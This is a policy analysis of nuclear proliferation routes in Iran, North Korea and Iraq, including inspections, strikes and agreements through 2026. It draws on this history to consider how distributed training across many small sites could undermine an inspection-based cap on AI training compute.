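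The old resolutions restrict plutonium work more tightly than the JCPOA did. Iran must suspend all reprocessing-related activity, including research, and all work on heavy-water projects. That includes building the Arak reactor and running the heavy-water plant, both of which the JCPOA had allowed. Iran came under its tightest legal limits on plutonium when inspectors could no longer check compliance. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated 4 June, records that the agency could not verify whether Iran had suspended its reprocessing-related activity or its heavy-water work.

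The United States and Israel began attacking Iran again on 28 February 2026. On 27 March Israel struck the heavy-water plant at Arak, in two stages according to Iran's atomic energy organisation. The IAEA, which now calls the site Khondab, then announced, based on satellite images, that the plant was severely damaged and no longer operational.

Several outlets misread the IAEA's statement about the plant as a statement about the reactor. MIA ran a story by the German agency dpa under the title *IAEA says Iran's Khondab reactor badly damaged, no longer operational* (2026), although the story quotes the IAEA's sentence about the plant. Nuclear Engineering International first correctly describes the damage to the plant and adds that it was unclear whether the reactor had been hit, but later in the article it applies the same IAEA statement to the reactor. Nuclear News' *IAEA provides updates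 on Iran nuclear facilities* (2026) reports the statement correctly. The error matters because it suggests that the reactor still worked after June 2025, when it had never operated. The IAEA's June 2026 report lists damage to both facilities in June 2025 but only to the plant in March 2026.

The phrase "no longer operational" is a little puzzling, since the agency had already reported that the plant stopped in June 2025. The agency's public statements do not establish whether Iran had repaired the plant over the winter or the second strike hit it while it was still idle. They also give an incomplete picture of the reactor, because no inspector has been inside since before the first strike.

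### Inspections and negotiations in 2026

Between 1 and 3 June 2026, inspectors visited the Bushehr power station, the only declared nuclear facility in Iran that they could reach that spring. Bushehr's spent fuel contains almost all of the plutonium in Iran, so the agency could still check that stock even though it had lost track of the enriched uranium.

The IAEA reported that it could not confirm whether Iran was reprocessing at three sites in Tehran, including a laboratory where Iran had experimented with separating plutonium in the 1990s. The three facilities are small, and none was damaged in the June 2025 strikes. The agency did not report any sign of reprocessing at them.

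Most of the attention went to uranium. *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 13 November 2026) described a confidential report in which the IAEA worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had declared the plant the day before the June 2025 war began, and the IAEA still did not know exactly where it was. Iran had not let inspectors back into any of the facilities bombed in that war.

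The memorandum that the United States and Iran signed in June 2026 also focuses on enrichment. Axios' *READ* (2026) gives the text as an American official read it to reporters. Iran reaffirms that it will not acquire nuclear weapons, and the two sides agree to settle what happens to the "stockpiled enriched material" and promise to discuss enrichment and other matters related to Iran's "nuclear needs". This text does not mention plutonium, heavy water or reprocessing.

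Two other clauses affect plutonium indirectly. Iran agrees to maintain the "status quo" of its nuclear programme until a final deal, which presumably means it may not rebuild at Arak. The United States agrees that a final deal will end the sanctions on Iran, including the UN Security Council resolutions, which ban reprocessing and heavy-water work. If a final deal lifted the resolutions and dealt only with uranium, Iran would be free to resume both, so the negotiators would have to write new plutonium limits to replace the existing ones.

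Public discussion in mid-2026, however, focused on uranium. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step* discusses diluting the highly enriched uranium and reports that an American official expected enrichment to be suspended for several years. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is a U.S.-Iran Deal Within Reach?* says the United States wants Iran to give up its enriched uranium and put a moratorium on its programme.

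Even the status quo was difficult to verify. Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, reported that IAEA head Rafael Grossi thought the memorandum required Iran to admit inspectors, but Iran's deputy foreign minister had said two days earlier that there were no plans to admit them.

### Why the two routes fared so differently

The table compares the JCPOA's limits with Iran's position just before the war of June 2025. The uranium figures are IAEA estimates, and the centrifuge count is from the Institute for Science and International Security (2025).

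| | JCPOA limit | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67 percent | up to 60 percent |
| Enriched uranium | about 200 kg | 9,875 kg |
| Centrifuges | 5,060 in use for enrichment | almost 22,000 installed |
| Arak reactor | redesigned, up to 20 MWt | unfinished, fuel for the redesign in production |
| Heavy water | 130 tonnes | unknown (131.5 tonnes in November 2019) |
| Reprocessing | none | none known |

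The uranium stock included 440.9 kg enriched to 60 percent. This contained about

440.9 × 0.60 ≈ 265 kg

of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, although Iran would have had to enrich it further for a typical weapon. On the plutonium side, Iran had not produced even one gram at Arak.

One explanation is that Iran had destroyed the core of its reactor. With the calandria removed, Iran could not run the IR-40 without making a new vessel, whereas it could raise its enrichment level by rearranging centrifuges it already had. That accounts for the first few years after 2018, but not for the whole period. Iran began dropping limits in May 2019, six years before Israel hit the reactor. By the estimates in the Belfer Center guide and the Princeton study, a determined effort begun then could have produced enough separated plutonium for a bomb by about the end of 2022, provided Iran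 had also built a reprocessing plant.

Those estimates may have overstated how fast Iran could build. Iran started building at Arak in 2004 and had still not finished 21 years later. Work was behind schedule before the deal, and it stayed behind schedule on a reactor that the deal allowed and Iran said it wanted. Iran might have struggled just as much to finish the reactor that the deal prohibited. But slow construction partly reflects underlying causes, and an inspector who saw only minor building work each May could not have told whether the cause was sanctions, the loss of foreign partners or a lack of interest in Tehran.

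Iran plausibly had little interest in plutonium, because centrifuges were giving it much more for its effort. In early 2025 the enrichment plant at Fordow was producing over 34 kg of 60 percent uranium a month, according to the IAEA. That amount contains about 20 kg of uranium-235, so the plant was producing a significant quantity roughly every five weeks. The original Arak reactor would have needed about a year to make a significant quantity of plutonium, and the redesigned one more than seven. Iran could also bury centrifuges under a mountain, as it did at Fordow, whereas a reactor under a dome is easy to find and hit.

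Enrichment was useful in negotiations too. In December 2020, parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20 percent and less access for inspectors. Parliament's speaker described the law as a "bargaining chip", Iran International reported. Iran could raise enrichment in a few months and offer to lower it again, which made enrichment a better threat than a half-built reactor.

Bushehr also supports this explanation. If the missing core at Arak had been the only obstacle, Iran could have built a reprocessing plant and used Bushehr's much larger supply of plutonium. There is no sign that it tried. But fear of Russia's reaction, or of detection by inspectors, might explain that restraint just as well as a preference for uranium.

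The strikes explain the least about why the plutonium and uranium routes differed, because they hit both routes after the two had already diverged. The Institute for Science and International Security assessed that the June 2025 attacks destroyed or disabled all of Iran's installed centrifuges. Five months later, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso judged in *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* that Iran could not enrich uranium in any significant way.

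After the attacks, about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium may still be in tunnels, mostly at Isfahan, where no inspector has seen it since the war began, while Arak had no plutonium to recover. An attack that stops production does not remove what a country has already produced, and Iran had been free to build up its uranium stock because the uranium limits had lapsed years before.

Iran's preference for enrichment and the slow pace of construction therefore seem to explain more of the period after 2019 than the empty reactor pit does. But the pit may have helped to create that preference. In 2019 Iran had thousands of working centrifuges and no reactor vessel, so enrichment was bound to look like the better investment. Nobody can know what Iran would have chosen if the original vessel had still been in place.

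The limits may also have had their largest effect before the American withdrawal. Iran had planned to start the IR-40 in 2014. If it had started the reactor by the end of 2015, the reactor would have made about 26 kg of plutonium by May 2019, at the rate of 7.7 kg a year that the Princeton group calculated. That would be enough for three bombs once separated. Iran would then have had a running reactor when it left the deal's limits, and Israel could not have bombed it without spreading radioactive material. But the start date might have slipped even without the limits, as every other date for Arak has.

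## North Korea and Iraq: one route closed, another left open

North Korea and Iraq are better tests than Iran of whether closing one route pushes a state towards another, because the JCPOA limited both of Iran's routes and both sets of limits then lapsed. An agreement in 1994 stopped North Korea from making plutonium but barely addressed uranium. In 1981 Israel bombed a reactor that it feared Iraq would use to make plutonium. North Korea and Iraq both went on to build secret uranium enrichment programmes.

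That sequence doesn't prove substitution, where a state takes up a second route because it has lost the first. A government that badly wants a bomb may try both routes anyway. If the closure is the cause, work on the second route should start or speed up soon afterwards, and should slow if the first route reopens.

### The Agreed Framework

In the early 1990s North Korea had a reprocessing plant and a small reactor, rated at 5 megawatts of electricity (MWe), at Yongbyon, about 75 km north of Pyongyang. It was also building two larger reactors of 50 and 200 MWe. All three used graphite and natural uranium fuel. The CIA concluded in 1993 that the country had already made enough plutonium for one or possibly two weapons, according to Pollack (2003), in *The United States, North Korea, and the End of the Agreed Framework*.

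North Korean technicians then began unloading the reactor's spent fuel without inspectors present. The fuel contained enough plutonium for five or six more bombs. In spring 1994 the Clinton administration planned an air attack on Yongbyon, although its officials assumed this would start a full-scale war. A visit to Pyongyang by former president Jimmy Carter calmed the crisis, and the two governments signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October.

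The *Agreed Framework* (1994), reproduced by Atomic Archive, gave North Korea a month to freeze its graphite reactors and "related facilities", including the reprocessing plant. The IAEA would monitor the freeze. The United States would organise a consortium to supply light-water reactors totalling 2,000 MWe by 2003, and would send 500,000 tons of heavy oil a year until the first reactor was finished. North Korea would then dismantle the frozen facilities. It would store its spent fuel safely and dispose of it without reprocessing in the country. American technicians sealed the roughly 8,000 fuel rods in canisters, which inspectors monitored.

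Two 1,000 MWe light-water reactors would each have produced about as much plutonium as Bushehr, far more than the small reactor they were to replace. The exchange made sense because North Korea could not make the enriched fuel the new reactors needed, so the suppliers would have kept some control. But the exchange also gave North Korea a civilian reason to learn to enrich uranium, as the redesigned Arak reactor later did for Iran.

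The word "enrichment" does not appear in the Agreed Framework. North Korea agreed to "consistently take steps to implement" a 1992 declaration in which the two Koreas had promised not to possess reprocessing or enrichment facilities. This was a promise to work towards keeping an earlier promise, and North Korea could also argue that buying parts for a centrifuge plant was not the same as possessing one.

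The deal also gave inspectors no way to look for such a plant. They could monitor the frozen sites and, once the reactor contract was signed, inspect the other declared ones. North Korea did not have to satisfy the IAEA that its nuclear declaration was complete until a "significant portion" of the light-water project was finished. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* notes that the first reactor, due in 2003, was unlikely to run before 2008. The construction delay therefore delayed the full inspections too.

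### The accusation of 2002

American intelligence agencies concluded in the summer of 2002 that North Korea had a covert enrichment programme, which it had probably begun in the late 1990s. In October James Kelly, an assistant secretary of state, raised this with officials in Pyongyang. They denied it at first. Then Kang Sok Ju, who had signed the Agreed Framework for North Korea, reportedly admitted it, but North Korean officials later resumed denying it and did so for years.

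By the end of the year both governments had abandoned the deal. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 January 2003 and reprocessed the stored fuel rods. A year later, officials at Yongbyon let Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, hold some of the new plutonium in a sealed glass jar. He wanted to feel whether it was warm, as plutonium should be, according to Stanford University Press' chapter summaries for *Hinge Points*, his book on the programme. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

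### Did the gap doom the deal?

President George W. Bush said in March 2003 that the United States had kept its word and North Korea had not: "While we felt the agreement was in force, North Korea was enriching uranium." The best support for this view is the CIA's estimate of November 2002. The CIA thought the centrifuge plant was at least three years from operating, but that once finished it could make enough material for two or more weapons a year. The frozen reactor could make enough plutonium for about one. If the CIA was right, North Korea was collecting oil and two free reactors for giving up one source of bomb material while it built a bigger one.

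The same estimate undercuts Bush's wording, since a plant three years from completion was not enriching anything. The Berggruen Institute's *We Are Teetering on the Edge of a Hinge Point* says that in October 2002 North Korea had no weapons, less than a few kilograms of plutonium, probably no highly enriched uranium and a fledgling centrifuge programme. It argues that Washington should have corrected the deal's deficiencies instead of destroying it. Hecker blames John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, who had wanted a hammer to smash the agreement. "Bolton's hammer", he writes in a passage quoted by Responsible Statecraft (2023), "gave us the North's bombs."

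The freeze held back enough plutonium for about 13 or 14 bombs. The canned rods contained enough for five or six, and eight more years of running the small reactor would have added enough for about eight. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2007) gives a similar upper limit based on the number of fuel rods North Korea made before closing its fuel plant, which could have yielded plutonium for at most 15 to 17 bombs. But the article also notes that North Korea had stopped reprocessing in autumn 1991, three years before the deal, so the Agreed Framework doesn't account for all of the restraint.

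The larger reactors might have mattered more. The 50 MWe one was nearly complete in the mid-1990s and had ten times the power of the small one, so by simple scaling it could have made enough plutonium for about ten bombs a year. The freeze lasted eight years, but it permanently ended construction of this reactor. When Hecker drove past in 2010, cranes were dismantling what his hosts called "ruined concrete structures and iron scrap".

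Hecker and Serbin (2021), in *North Korea Hinge Points*, estimate that North Korea had no nuclear weapons in 2000, enough material for four to six in 2008, about 25 in 2016 and about 45 in 2020. They call all these figures highly uncertain. The estimate of zero for 2000 is also disputed. In November 2002 the CIA told Congress that North Korea already had one or two weapons, which would make the freeze look less valuable. Pollack shows that during the 1990s the agency had said only that North Korea had enough plutonium for one or two weapons, and that it returned to that wording two months later.

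By December 2020, according to the same estimates, North Korea had 25 to 48 kg of plutonium and roughly 650 to 900 kg of highly enriched uranium. That is three to six significant quantities of plutonium and 23 to 32 of uranium, if the uranium was 90 percent enriched. The National Interest's *North Korean Nuclear Diplomacy Worked*, written after the third nuclear test, gives more than 60 kg of plutonium, which looks too high even allowing for what the tests used. Critics of the deal can fairly say that the uranium route, which it neglected, became the main one, but North Korea probably made almost all of that uranium after the deal ended.

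Pollack blames both governments for the collapse. North Korea resented the late reactors, the United States resented the delay in accounting for past plutonium work, and the intelligence gave each of them grounds to drop an agreement it no longer liked. As recently as 2001, senior American officials had acknowledged that North Korea was meeting its obligations. On this account, the missing enrichment clause made the deal easy to abandon but did not force either government to do so. Whether or not North Korea was acting in good faith, the American response was badly matched to the problem. The United States responded to a centrifuge plant that was years away by giving up a freeze on plutonium that North Korea could separate within months.

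### The centrifuge hall

On 12 November 2010 North Korean officials took Hecker to a building at Yongbyon. He had expected a few small cascades but saw more than a thousand centrifuges in a clean, modern hall, a sight he calls "stunning" in Hecker (2010), *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*. The chief engineer said there were 2,000, with a capacity of 8,000 separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment effort) a year. Hecker calculated that the plant could make fuel for the small light-water reactor North Korea was building nearby or, with the cascades rearranged, up to 40 kg of highly enriched uranium a year. At 90 percent enrichment that is about 1.4 significant quantities, somewhat below the CIA's forecast of two or more weapons a year.

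The machines seemed to be P2s, a Pakistani type. Albright and Brannan (2011), in *Disabling North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Program*, noted that the P2 was more advanced than the type Iran had installed in large numbers at Natanz, and that North Korea appeared to have done better than Iran in less time. North Korean officials said they had started building in April 2009 and finished a few days before the visit. Hecker could not confirm that the plant was running, and thought cascades of this size normally took much longer to bring into operation. One obvious explanation for the speed is that North Korea had practised somewhere else first.

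The history only partly fits substitution. Hecker believes North Korea began enrichment work in the 1970s or 1980s, long before the freeze, and sped it up in the 1990s through dealings with A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold centrifuge technology. The freeze may have made Khan's offer more attractive, but North Korea might have accepted it even if its plutonium programme had still been active.

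North Korea's choices after 2003 are harder to explain as substitution. The plutonium route was open again, yet the country invested heavily in uranium. It even put the centrifuges in the building where it used to make fuel rods for the plutonium reactor, which made new plutonium harder to produce.

### Osirak

In the mid-1970s, Iraq asked France for a graphite reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year. France refused and instead sold it a research reactor cooled with ordinary water. The reactor, known as Osirak, stood at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. Eight Israeli aircraft destroyed it in under two minutes on 7 June 1981, before it had started up.

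The dispute over the strike begins with how much plutonium Osirak could have made. Its fuel, at 93 percent uranium-235, would have made very little, so Iraq would have had to place natural uranium in or around the core to make more. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) collects the competing estimates. The highest comes from Jeremy Tamsett, whose article Reiter considers the best defence of the strike.

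| Estimate | Plutonium a year | Time to make 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA (1983) | 1 kg | 8 years |
| Iraqi scientists (1979) | 2 kg | 4 years |
| French | 4 kg | 2 years |
| Israeli | 8 kg | 1 year |
| Tamsett | 25 kg | 4 months |

The CIA also calculated that a blanket of uranium around the core could raise the output to 10 kg, but strongly doubted that Iraq could build one unnoticed. French technicians worked at the reactor every day, and the IAEA planned visits every two to four weeks. By one account, diverting enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken about 1,200 movements of heavy, highly radioactive rods in and out of the pool. France could have cut off the fuel as soon as it found out. Reiter concludes that inspection would probably have stopped Iraq. The higher estimates do little to weaken that conclusion, because they all assume that Iraq would have been unobserved.

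Reiter is less convincing on the fuel. France wanted to switch Iraq to fuel enriched to only about 7 percent, which he says is less suited to making plutonium. But such fuel contains far more uranium-238, so more plutonium would have formed in the fuel itself. Its advantage was that nobody could make a bomb directly from it, as Iraq later tried to do with the highly enriched fuel.

### Iraq's turn to uranium

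After the strike, Iraq tried and failed to buy another reactor. It then planned a secret 40-MWt heavy-water reactor, the same power and basic type as Arak, but the plan never got beyond theoretical studies. Meanwhile, its leaders had formally decided in late 1981 to enrich uranium. Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, describes work on at least five enrichment methods.

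The main one was electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb. A machine gives uranium atoms an electric charge and fires them through a magnetic field. The lighter atoms curve slightly more and land in a different collector. The method is slow and wastes uranium, but the United States had declassified much of it, and the main equipment was not on export-control lists. It also needed no fast-moving parts, which suited inexperienced engineers.

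Iraq planned 90 separators at Al Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, to make about 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year. By January 1991, when American and allied aircraft bombed the site, it had installed eight. In their best month they ran at about 5 percent of their design output. Iraq's electromagnetic programme had by then made about 640 g of uranium enriched to 7.2 percent on average, and 685 g enriched to 4 percent. The uranium-235 in all of this came to

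640 × 0.072 + 685 × 0.04 ≈ 73 g,

or about a 340th of a significant quantity. The centrifuge programme had German help and was making steadier progress, but it too was a few years from a working plant.

In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, Iraq ordered a crash programme to build one bomb within six months. It planned to use highly enriched reactor fuel that it already held under IAEA safeguards, including fuel France had supplied for the Osirak reactor. Gulf War bombing stopped the work when it was several months behind schedule. Israel had destroyed Osirak nine years before the programme began, but Iraq still had the fuel, which was the closest thing it had to bomb material.

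### Did the strike help or hurt?

American agencies were already unsure in the 1980s whether Israel's strike would have a lasting effect. A State Department assessment from August 1981, quoted in The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021), called it a temporary setback that might have heightened Iraq's interest in weapons. In *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), the CIA judged that the setback was significant but that Iraq's long-range ambitions had probably not changed.

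In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer re-examines the strike using new Iraqi sources, including interviews with scientists from the programme, and finds that it had mixed effects. The strike set off a covert weapons programme "that did not previously exist", but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. Her article, as quoted by USC Dornsife, describes Iraq's effort before the strike as "both directionless and disorganized". In a later Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, she adds that Iraq meant to use Osirak to gain know-how for a future, uninspected reactor, not to make plutonium for weapons.

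Betts (2006) goes further in *The Osirak Fallacy*. He sees no evidence that the strike delayed Iraq at all and thinks it may have sped the programme up. Reiter largely agrees, and adds that in 1991 Iraq had still not solved several bomb-design problems that it would have faced with either plutonium or enriched uranium. Tamsett disagrees, arguing that Iraq had no bomb by 1991 because the strike pushed it from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which it could not master in time.

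All sides accept that Iraq moved to uranium, but they disagree about what it would have done with Osirak intact, and in particular whether it had a weapons programme before the June 1981 strike. Reiter reports that Saddam Hussein ordered his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979. His source is Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist whom former colleagues and inspectors have accused of exaggerating his role. Albright records some enrichment research in the 1970s, but no decision to build on it until after the strike. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who led the enrichment programme, told inspectors that it could not have gone ahead without the attack. He had his own reasons to see it that way, since Saddam had held him in prison since 1979 and brought him back in September 1981 to work on the programme.

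Braut-Hegghammer's mixed verdict fits this evidence best. Tamsett is right that enrichment was harder, but this delayed Iraq only if it could have got plutonium from Osirak under inspection, and it probably couldn't have.

### How fast, how costly and how visible

Iraq is the stronger case for substitution, because it decided to enrich uranium within about six months of the strike and the man in charge connected the two. But Saddam also told Jafar that Iraq would need something to deter Israel, so the strike gave him a new reason to want a bomb, and nobody can separate that effect from the effect of closing the route. North Korea lost its plutonium route through a deal that rewarded it for stopping, and the evidence that this closure caused the enrichment is much weaker.

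In both countries the second route was slow. Iraq did not separate any uranium until January 1986. Albright thinks its electromagnetic plant could not have produced a first 15 kg before 1992, 11 years after the strike, and probably not before 1993 or 1994. In North Korea, 16 years passed between the freeze and Hecker's visit, or 11 if a hidden plant had opened as early as the CIA thought possible. Iran, with its centrifuges already in place, needed only months. A state's progress on the second route seems to matter more than how firmly the first is closed.

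It was also expensive for Iraq. Albright puts the cost of its enrichment work at more than $1 billion. By Reiter's figures, the whole nuclear programme grew after the strike from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Nobody outside North Korea knows what its programme cost.

Inspectors saw almost none of this. American intelligence noticed North Korea's purchases of centrifuge materials in 2001, but the hall went undetected even though it was in the middle of a site that satellites watched constantly. Hecker had been inside the same building in February 2008, when it was still a fuel-rod workshop. North Korea expelled the last inspectors in April 2009, the month it said construction began. Hecker worried most that there was a second plant elsewhere, of the same size or larger, set up to make bomb-grade uranium.

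Iraq hid its work closer to the inspectors. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* notes that much of the research on electromagnetic separation took place at Tuwaitha itself, in other buildings. At Al Tarmiya, Iraq buried the power lines to hide how much electricity the plant used. The IAEA discovered the programme only after the 1991 war, using powers the Security Council had given it over a defeated country. Even then, Iraq buried the equipment and moved it between sites in convoys. Its soldiers once fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks leaving by a back gate, according to FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*.

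Jafar had advised Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and learn to deceive the inspectors. The inspectors could therefore go to Tuwaitha throughout the 1980s and confirm that the reactor was still in ruins, but under the safeguards of the time they normally visited only the places Iraq had declared.

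## Training one AI model across many sites

A compute cap that relied on inspecting large data centres would have the weakness that Iraq exploited at Tuwaitha, where inspectors saw only the places Iraq had declared. Developers could get around such a cap if they could train a powerful model across many small sites. Until recently they mostly couldn't, because the chips in a training run had to exchange data very quickly, but newer methods need to exchange far less. By March 2026, about 20 groups of chips linked by ordinary internet connections had trained a model with 72 billion parameters, though with only about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models of 2025.

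### Why training normally needs one cluster

Training repeats one step hundreds of thousands of times. The chips process a batch of text, calculate how each parameter should change to predict that text better, and adjust the parameters. The list of changes is called the gradient. To save time, a developer gives each of several groups of chips its own copy of the model and a share of each batch, which is called data parallelism. At every step the groups average their gradients so that all the copies stay identical. No group can start the next step until this exchange is finished.

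The gradient contains one number for every parameter, so it is as large as the model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. At 60 megabits per second (Mb/s), a typical home upload speed, exchanging the gradient once would take about eight days. The full training run needed about 235,000 exchanges, which would take about 5,000 years at that speed.

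Large models also don't fit on one chip, so developers split each copy across many chips, which must pass intermediate results to one another within each step. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe the equipment this takes. Chips in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, and servers in the same cluster exchange tens of gigabytes a second, with delays of a few millionths of a second. Delays this short are physically impossible between cities, since light takes about 500 millionths of a second to cross 100 km of optical fibre.

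Because every chip waits for the others, one failure stops the whole run. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. A company that owns the cluster can replace a faulty chip and restart from a saved copy. A network of strangers' computers, with machines leaving every few minutes, would spend most of its time restarting.

### Many steps alone, then an average

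In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind published a way to exchange data much less often. In the method of Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, each site holds a full copy of the model and trains it alone for a set number of steps, often between 100 and 500. The site then works out how far its copy has moved from the shared starting point. If θ is the shared model and θᵢ is the copy at site *i* after training alone, the average change over *k* sites is

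Δ = (1/k) × Σ (θ − θᵢ).

The sites use Δ to update the shared model, adding some momentum from earlier rounds, then all start the next round from the result. With eight groups of chips and a standard collection of web text, the method performed as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

However, the copies diverge while they train separately, and later work found that this makes training less efficient. Epoch AI, using measurements from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), estimates that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the compute. If the same penalty applied to every further eightfold increase, a run over 10,000 sites would need about six times the compute of a central one for the same result. This extends the trend a long way, so the sixfold figure is little more than a guess.

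Other methods make each exchange smaller. A site can use 8 or 4 bits for each change it sends, instead of 32. It can send only the largest changes and save the rest for the next round. It can also send part of the model while its chips are still working on another part.

### How much time the links cost

The start-up Prime Intellect used DiLoCo in late 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a run on up to 14 servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips, in as many as eight data centres on three continents. The servers trained alone for 100 steps, which took 38 minutes, and then exchanged their changes to the model at 8 bits per parameter.

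A full set of changes was therefore 10 gigabytes. The servers passed data around a ring, which meant that each one sent roughly twice that amount, or 160 gigabits. On a link of one gigabit per second (Gb/s), the exchange takes 160 seconds. The share of time lost is

160 ÷ (38 × 60 + 160) ≈ 6.6 percent.

The real links ran at between 0.5 and 4 Gb/s, and the same calculation gives a loss of 12 percent at the slowest speed and 2 percent at the fastest. The team measured 103 seconds per exchange when all the servers were in the United States, a loss of 4.3 percent, and 469 seconds when they were spread around the world, a loss of 17 percent. The worldwide loss is higher than the 12 percent calculated for the slowest stated speed. Jaghouar and colleagues found that connections slowed without warning, and a ring can go no faster than its slowest link.

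Ordinary data parallelism would have been impractical on this equipment because the chips would have sat idle 97 percent of the time. The servers would have exchanged 32-bit gradients after every 23-second step, and each exchange would have taken 640 seconds at 1 Gb/s.

### The public runs

Covenant-72B is probably the largest public run of this kind. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues called it the largest to date in their March 2026 paper, *Covenant-72B*. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips could join, and a blockchain system checked and rewarded contributions. In July, Avraham and colleagues reported on Pluralis-8B, which ran mostly on consumer graphics cards. The compute figures below assume six operations per parameter per token, which is a rule of thumb.

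| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Training text | 1 trillion tokens | 1.1 trillion tokens | 0.5 trillion tokens |
| Compute | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP |
| Participants | up to 14 servers at once | up to 20 groups at once | 330 computers over 40 days |
| Links | 0.5–4 Gb/s | 0.5 Gb/s down, 0.11 Gb/s up | ordinary internet |
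| Reported loss | 4–17 percent of time | 5.5 percent of time | 37 percent of efficiency |

The last row uses two different measures. The figures for the first two runs count only the time chips spent waiting, which leaves out any loss of quality from copies of the model drifting apart. The Pluralis figure compares the text processed per unit of computing power with that of a central cluster, so it includes more kinds of waste.

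Covenant-72B's 5.5 percent also looks too good for the stated link speeds. Each group sent one in 64 of its changes at 14 bits each, or about 2 gigabytes for 72 billion parameters. Uploading that at 0.11 Gb/s takes more than two minutes, but Lidin and colleagues report an average of 70 seconds for the whole exchange, including downloads. Perhaps most participants had faster connections than stated.

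The model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 65.6 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained in the conventional way on nearly twice as much text. It did slightly worse than Llama 2 on some other tests. But Llama 2 dates from 2023 and was trained on different data, so the comparison can't rule out that spreading the chips across sites hurt the model's performance.

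Pluralis-8B went further in that no participant held the whole model. The organisers split it into seven stages and each computer worked on one, so a consumer card with too little memory for the whole model could still help train it. Software compressed the results passing between stages about a hundredfold. The run continued through 607 departures.

### Reinforcement learning needs fast links even less

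Developers now put much of their effort into reinforcement learning, which comes after the main training. The model attempts problems, software marks the answers, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make successful answers more likely. Most of the computing goes into producing answers, which computers can do without communicating with each other.

Prime Intellect tried this on QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes the run, in which a central cluster adjusted the model while volunteers around the world produced the answers used in training. Epoch AI counted more than 800 participating machines. Each new version of the model was 62 gigabytes and took 14 minutes on average to send out, at about 590 Mb/s. Almost nobody had to wait, because the volunteers kept working with a slightly older version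 in the meantime. Based on the batch size, the maximum answer length and the two weeks of running, the run used at most about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The true figure was probably several times lower, because the target length for answers was well below the maximum.

INTELLECT-2 improved only slightly on the model it started from. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 76.6 to 78.8 percent, and its score for following instructions fell. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) cites later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the starting model. The project is good evidence that the logistics of training across many sites work, but not that the resulting model justified the effort. Prime Intellect ran its next, larger project, INTELLECT-3, in a central cluster.

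INTELLECT-2 also shows that a compute cap's coverage depends on which computation it counts. The volunteers did about 4.5 times as much computation as the central cluster, which adjusted the model's parameters. A cap that counted only the cluster's work would have missed more than four-fifths of the total.

### Far from the frontier, closer to a cap

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about one-thousandth as much compute as the largest conventional runs, such as the one for xAI's Grok 4. The compute used in internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest conventional runs. If both rates held, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and close in about five years, though Epoch AI's own estimate is five and a half.

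Epoch AI doubts that the growth will last that long, mainly because somebody has to supply the chips. It thinks the bandwidth problem can be solved. One precedent it considered, the volunteer protein-simulation project Folding@home, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, which would come to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 100 days. Another, the Bitcoin network, represents about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI concluded that internet projects were unlikely to match the frontier this decade.

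The Folding@home number is a high estimate. Kryś and colleagues warn that the project's operations don't translate directly into AI training, which is a very different workload. With the sixfold penalty for 10,000 sites, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would equal about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a central cluster.

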